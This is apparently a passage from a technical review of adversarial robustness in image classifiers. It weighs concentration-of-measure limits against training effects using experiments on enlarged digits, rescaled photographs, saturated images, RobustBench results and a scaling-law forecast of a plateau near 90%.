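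Networks with ordinary training were much easier to fool on larger versions of the digit images. The theoretical limit was the same at every size, so Shafahi and his co-authors blamed the training process. A likely reason is that the pixels within each square are identical in the training images, so nothing teaches the network to ignore differences that an adversary adds there. Melamed's result on two-layer networks describes a similar effect for data in a flat subspace.

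Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely. The curve of vulnerability against budget doubled in width from the original digits to the 56 × 56 versions, and doubled again at 112 × 112. Vulnerability also rose abruptly around a critical budget, as the isoperimetric bounds suggest. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. But networks far from the limit would show the same doubling if training worked equally well at every size. Later estimates of concentration count against the idea, because they allow far more ℓ2 robustness on the original digits than trained networks achieved.

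Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that complexity matters more than dimension. They argued that photographs vary in more ways than digits, so the maximum density of each class is lower and the limit on robustness is stricter.

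The comparison supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Photographs still have such high densities that the bound guarantees nothing at the usual perturbation sizes. More complex images are also harder to learn from a fixed number of examples, which could produce the same difference.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

Copying pixels is an artificial way to enlarge an image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets: one of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, one of 30 kinds of food, and one of images from ten AI generators, where the task was to identify which generator made each image. They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, using four architectures and four training methods or defences.

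They measured perturbations by the mean squared change per colour value, ε²/n. This measure stays constant if the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to √n, as it should for enlarged digits. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change at which their attack fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the result for the most robust network at each resolution, converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value and to an ℓ2 length.

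| Task | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.6% of range | 0.66% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.75% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.84% | 0.18% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks needed a much smaller change per colour value, but the total length of the change grew between 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold. If the images behaved like enlarged digits, the length would have grown 6.25-fold. If each class filled the cube with a bounded density, the isoperimetric bound would have ruled out any growth with dimension.

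This intermediate result doesn't show that a weaker form of the geometric limit applies. The averaging construction works for any image, so a classifier for 256-pixel images could average 4 × 4 blocks and pass the result to a classifier for 64-pixel images. It would withstand the same mean squared change as the smaller classifier. On the seeds, that is nine times what the best 256-pixel network withstood, and on the other two tasks it is about 4 and 11 times. Some accuracy would be lost, because networks for small images were generally less accurate, and the researchers shrank their images by interpolation rather than exact averaging. Still, the higher resolution did not force the networks to be so fragile, which suggests that the cause was their training.

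One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the encoder's input never changes size. Even so, without any defence, the mean squared change needed to fool this network on the seeds fell tenfold as the original images grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Larger images let an adversary use finer patterns, and these patterns apparently affect the network's output.

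Concentration of measure gives no useful prediction for these images. For the 32 × 32 pixel seeds, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes informative only when the typical change per value reaches about half the full range.

### Choosing the wrong label

In a targeted attack, the adversary also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors proved that this requires little extra perturbation when classes have a bounded density on the cube. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, the additional ℓ2 length is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in any dimension, or 0.86 for ten equally large regions. If the mean squared change stays fixed as the dimension n grows, the total length grows with √n, and the extra length becomes negligible by comparison.

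In their experiments, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, averaged over target labels. As the number of pixels rose from 64 to 400, this ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on the seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 on the food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on the image generators. The targeted perturbations were longer by about 0.7 to 3.2 in ℓ2 norm.

These values are of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical one, but the theorem's assumptions don't hold for photographs. The extra distance would also be modest if a network's boundaries with the other labels were all about equally far from the image. Either geometry or training could therefore explain the result.

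### Changing the pixels but not the meaning

Robustness can also change a great deal when the labels and the number of pixels stay the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tasks whose inputs are spread evenly over a cube. The label depends on whether a single pixel is brighter than 1/2 in the first task, and on whether the average brightness is above 1/2 in the second. Both tasks have the same concentration function, and a perfect classifier exists for each. As in the earlier cube example, an ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 rarely changes the first classifier's answer. With 3,072 dimensions, the same perturbation can shift the average brightness by six standard deviations, so the second classifier is vulnerable on practically every input.

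Ding and colleagues then altered real images and trained new networks on each version. For CIFAR-10, they saturated the colours by pushing every value towards 0 or 1. The objects remained recognizable, and ordinary networks classified moderately saturated images almost as well as the originals. But for adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pushing values towards mid-grey lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Brightening or darkening the photographs also had a large effect.

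In the extreme case where every value is exactly 0 or 1, a classifier can round its input and remove any perturbation smaller than 1/2. On MNIST digits rounded this way, Ding and colleagues trained a network with 97.65% accuracy and a proven error of at most 3.00% under attack. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%.

They tested two simple explanations for the trend. Saturated images lie near the corners of the cube, which leaves the adversary less room, but letting the adversary leave the cube didn't remove the differences between versions. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robustness. At a distance of 7.01, for example, robustness was 90.3%, 95.5% and 98.6%.

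Concentration cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result either. For the original photographs and an error rate of 5%, the half-space estimates put the limit on robust accuracy at 93.7% or more, and no transformation can raise it above 95%, a gain of at most 1.3 percentage points. Measured robust accuracy rose by 36 points, which suggests that training finds a robust classifier much more easily on some versions of the same images.

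### How many directions a network's classes fill

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the dimension that matters belongs to neither the pixels nor the data but to the network. For each class, they consider all inputs to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident enough. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples,

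(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal components. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, it fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust ones. Samples from a few of those networks' classes began to look like a horse, a dog or a deer. An ordinary ImageNet network filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

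Salvatore and his co-authors conclude that a class region that fills so much of the space lies close to every image, and that robustness requires shrinking it. But the method itself produces part of the correlation. A tiny change to the starting noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples remain almost identical to that noise, which varies equally in every direction. A high ratio may therefore result from fragility rather than cause it.

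The experiment shows that training can greatly change this dimension while the images stay the same. Salvatore and colleagues contrast this with accounts based on concentration of measure, in which the input space or the data determines the relevant dimension.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the robust accuracy of published networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table shows the best result available by the end of each year. The 2018 figure is for Madry's adversarially trained network and comes from Ding and colleagues, who cite a different attack.

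| Year | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45.8% | – | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 69.2% | 29.2% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 82.3% | 38.1% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 85.0% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 85.0% | 59.7% |

The images have not changed, so the gains must come from better training, larger networks and more data. The networks of 2018 were well below any limit imposed by the geometry of photographs. However, progress has slowed, and the newest entries in the list date from 2024.

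Bunzel's figure of 75.3% for the best CIFAR-10 network is probably out of date. It seems to belong to a network that uses MeanSparse, an operation added after adversarial training. Croce and colleagues list a MeanSparse network with the same accuracy on unperturbed images, 93.6%, but only 73.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench records that a stronger attack cut a MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. The network without MeanSparse scores 42.66%, so the apparent improvement disappeared. With 73.7% as the best result for CIFAR-10, the gap between trained networks and the limit from concentration is slightly larger than it would be with Bunzel's figure.

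These scores are upper bounds, because a stronger attack may exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and it is much smaller. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best earlier method in the 2026 comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues certified 60% of images, while 85.0% survive known attacks.

### A predicted plateau

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and three co-authors asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic images, it has the form

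loss = A/p^a + B/N^b + E,

where p is the number of parameters, N is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but E remains.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7%. The older network was therefore not held back by a lack of parameters. Bartoldson and his co-authors then used more computation to train the network that still holds the record of 73.7%.

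The same formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

This forecast extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. E includes every error that this method cannot remove, so the fit alone cannot show whether the remaining 10% comes from the images, their labels or the method. A better method could reach the plateau with far less compute, and Bartoldson and his co-authors call for one.

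### What people see in the attacked images

To find out whether ambiguous images could explain the plateau, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. The three people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions, so the perturbations had affected human perception as well as the network's output.

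On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly without error, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues see the match as support for the prediction.

The match could be a coincidence. The study had only three participants, all researchers on the project, and nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people. An attack on a classifier that sees exactly as people do would look for perturbations that fool people, and might find many more. The 90.5% therefore does not measure human robust accuracy, and a classifier with human-like vision could score lower on the benchmark.

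Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

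Ambiguous images thus account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error under attack. They reveal a real limit of the benchmark, but it comes from photographs close to a true boundary between classes and would exist even without concentration of measure in the data. The other 19 points come from images in which people could still recognize the original object.
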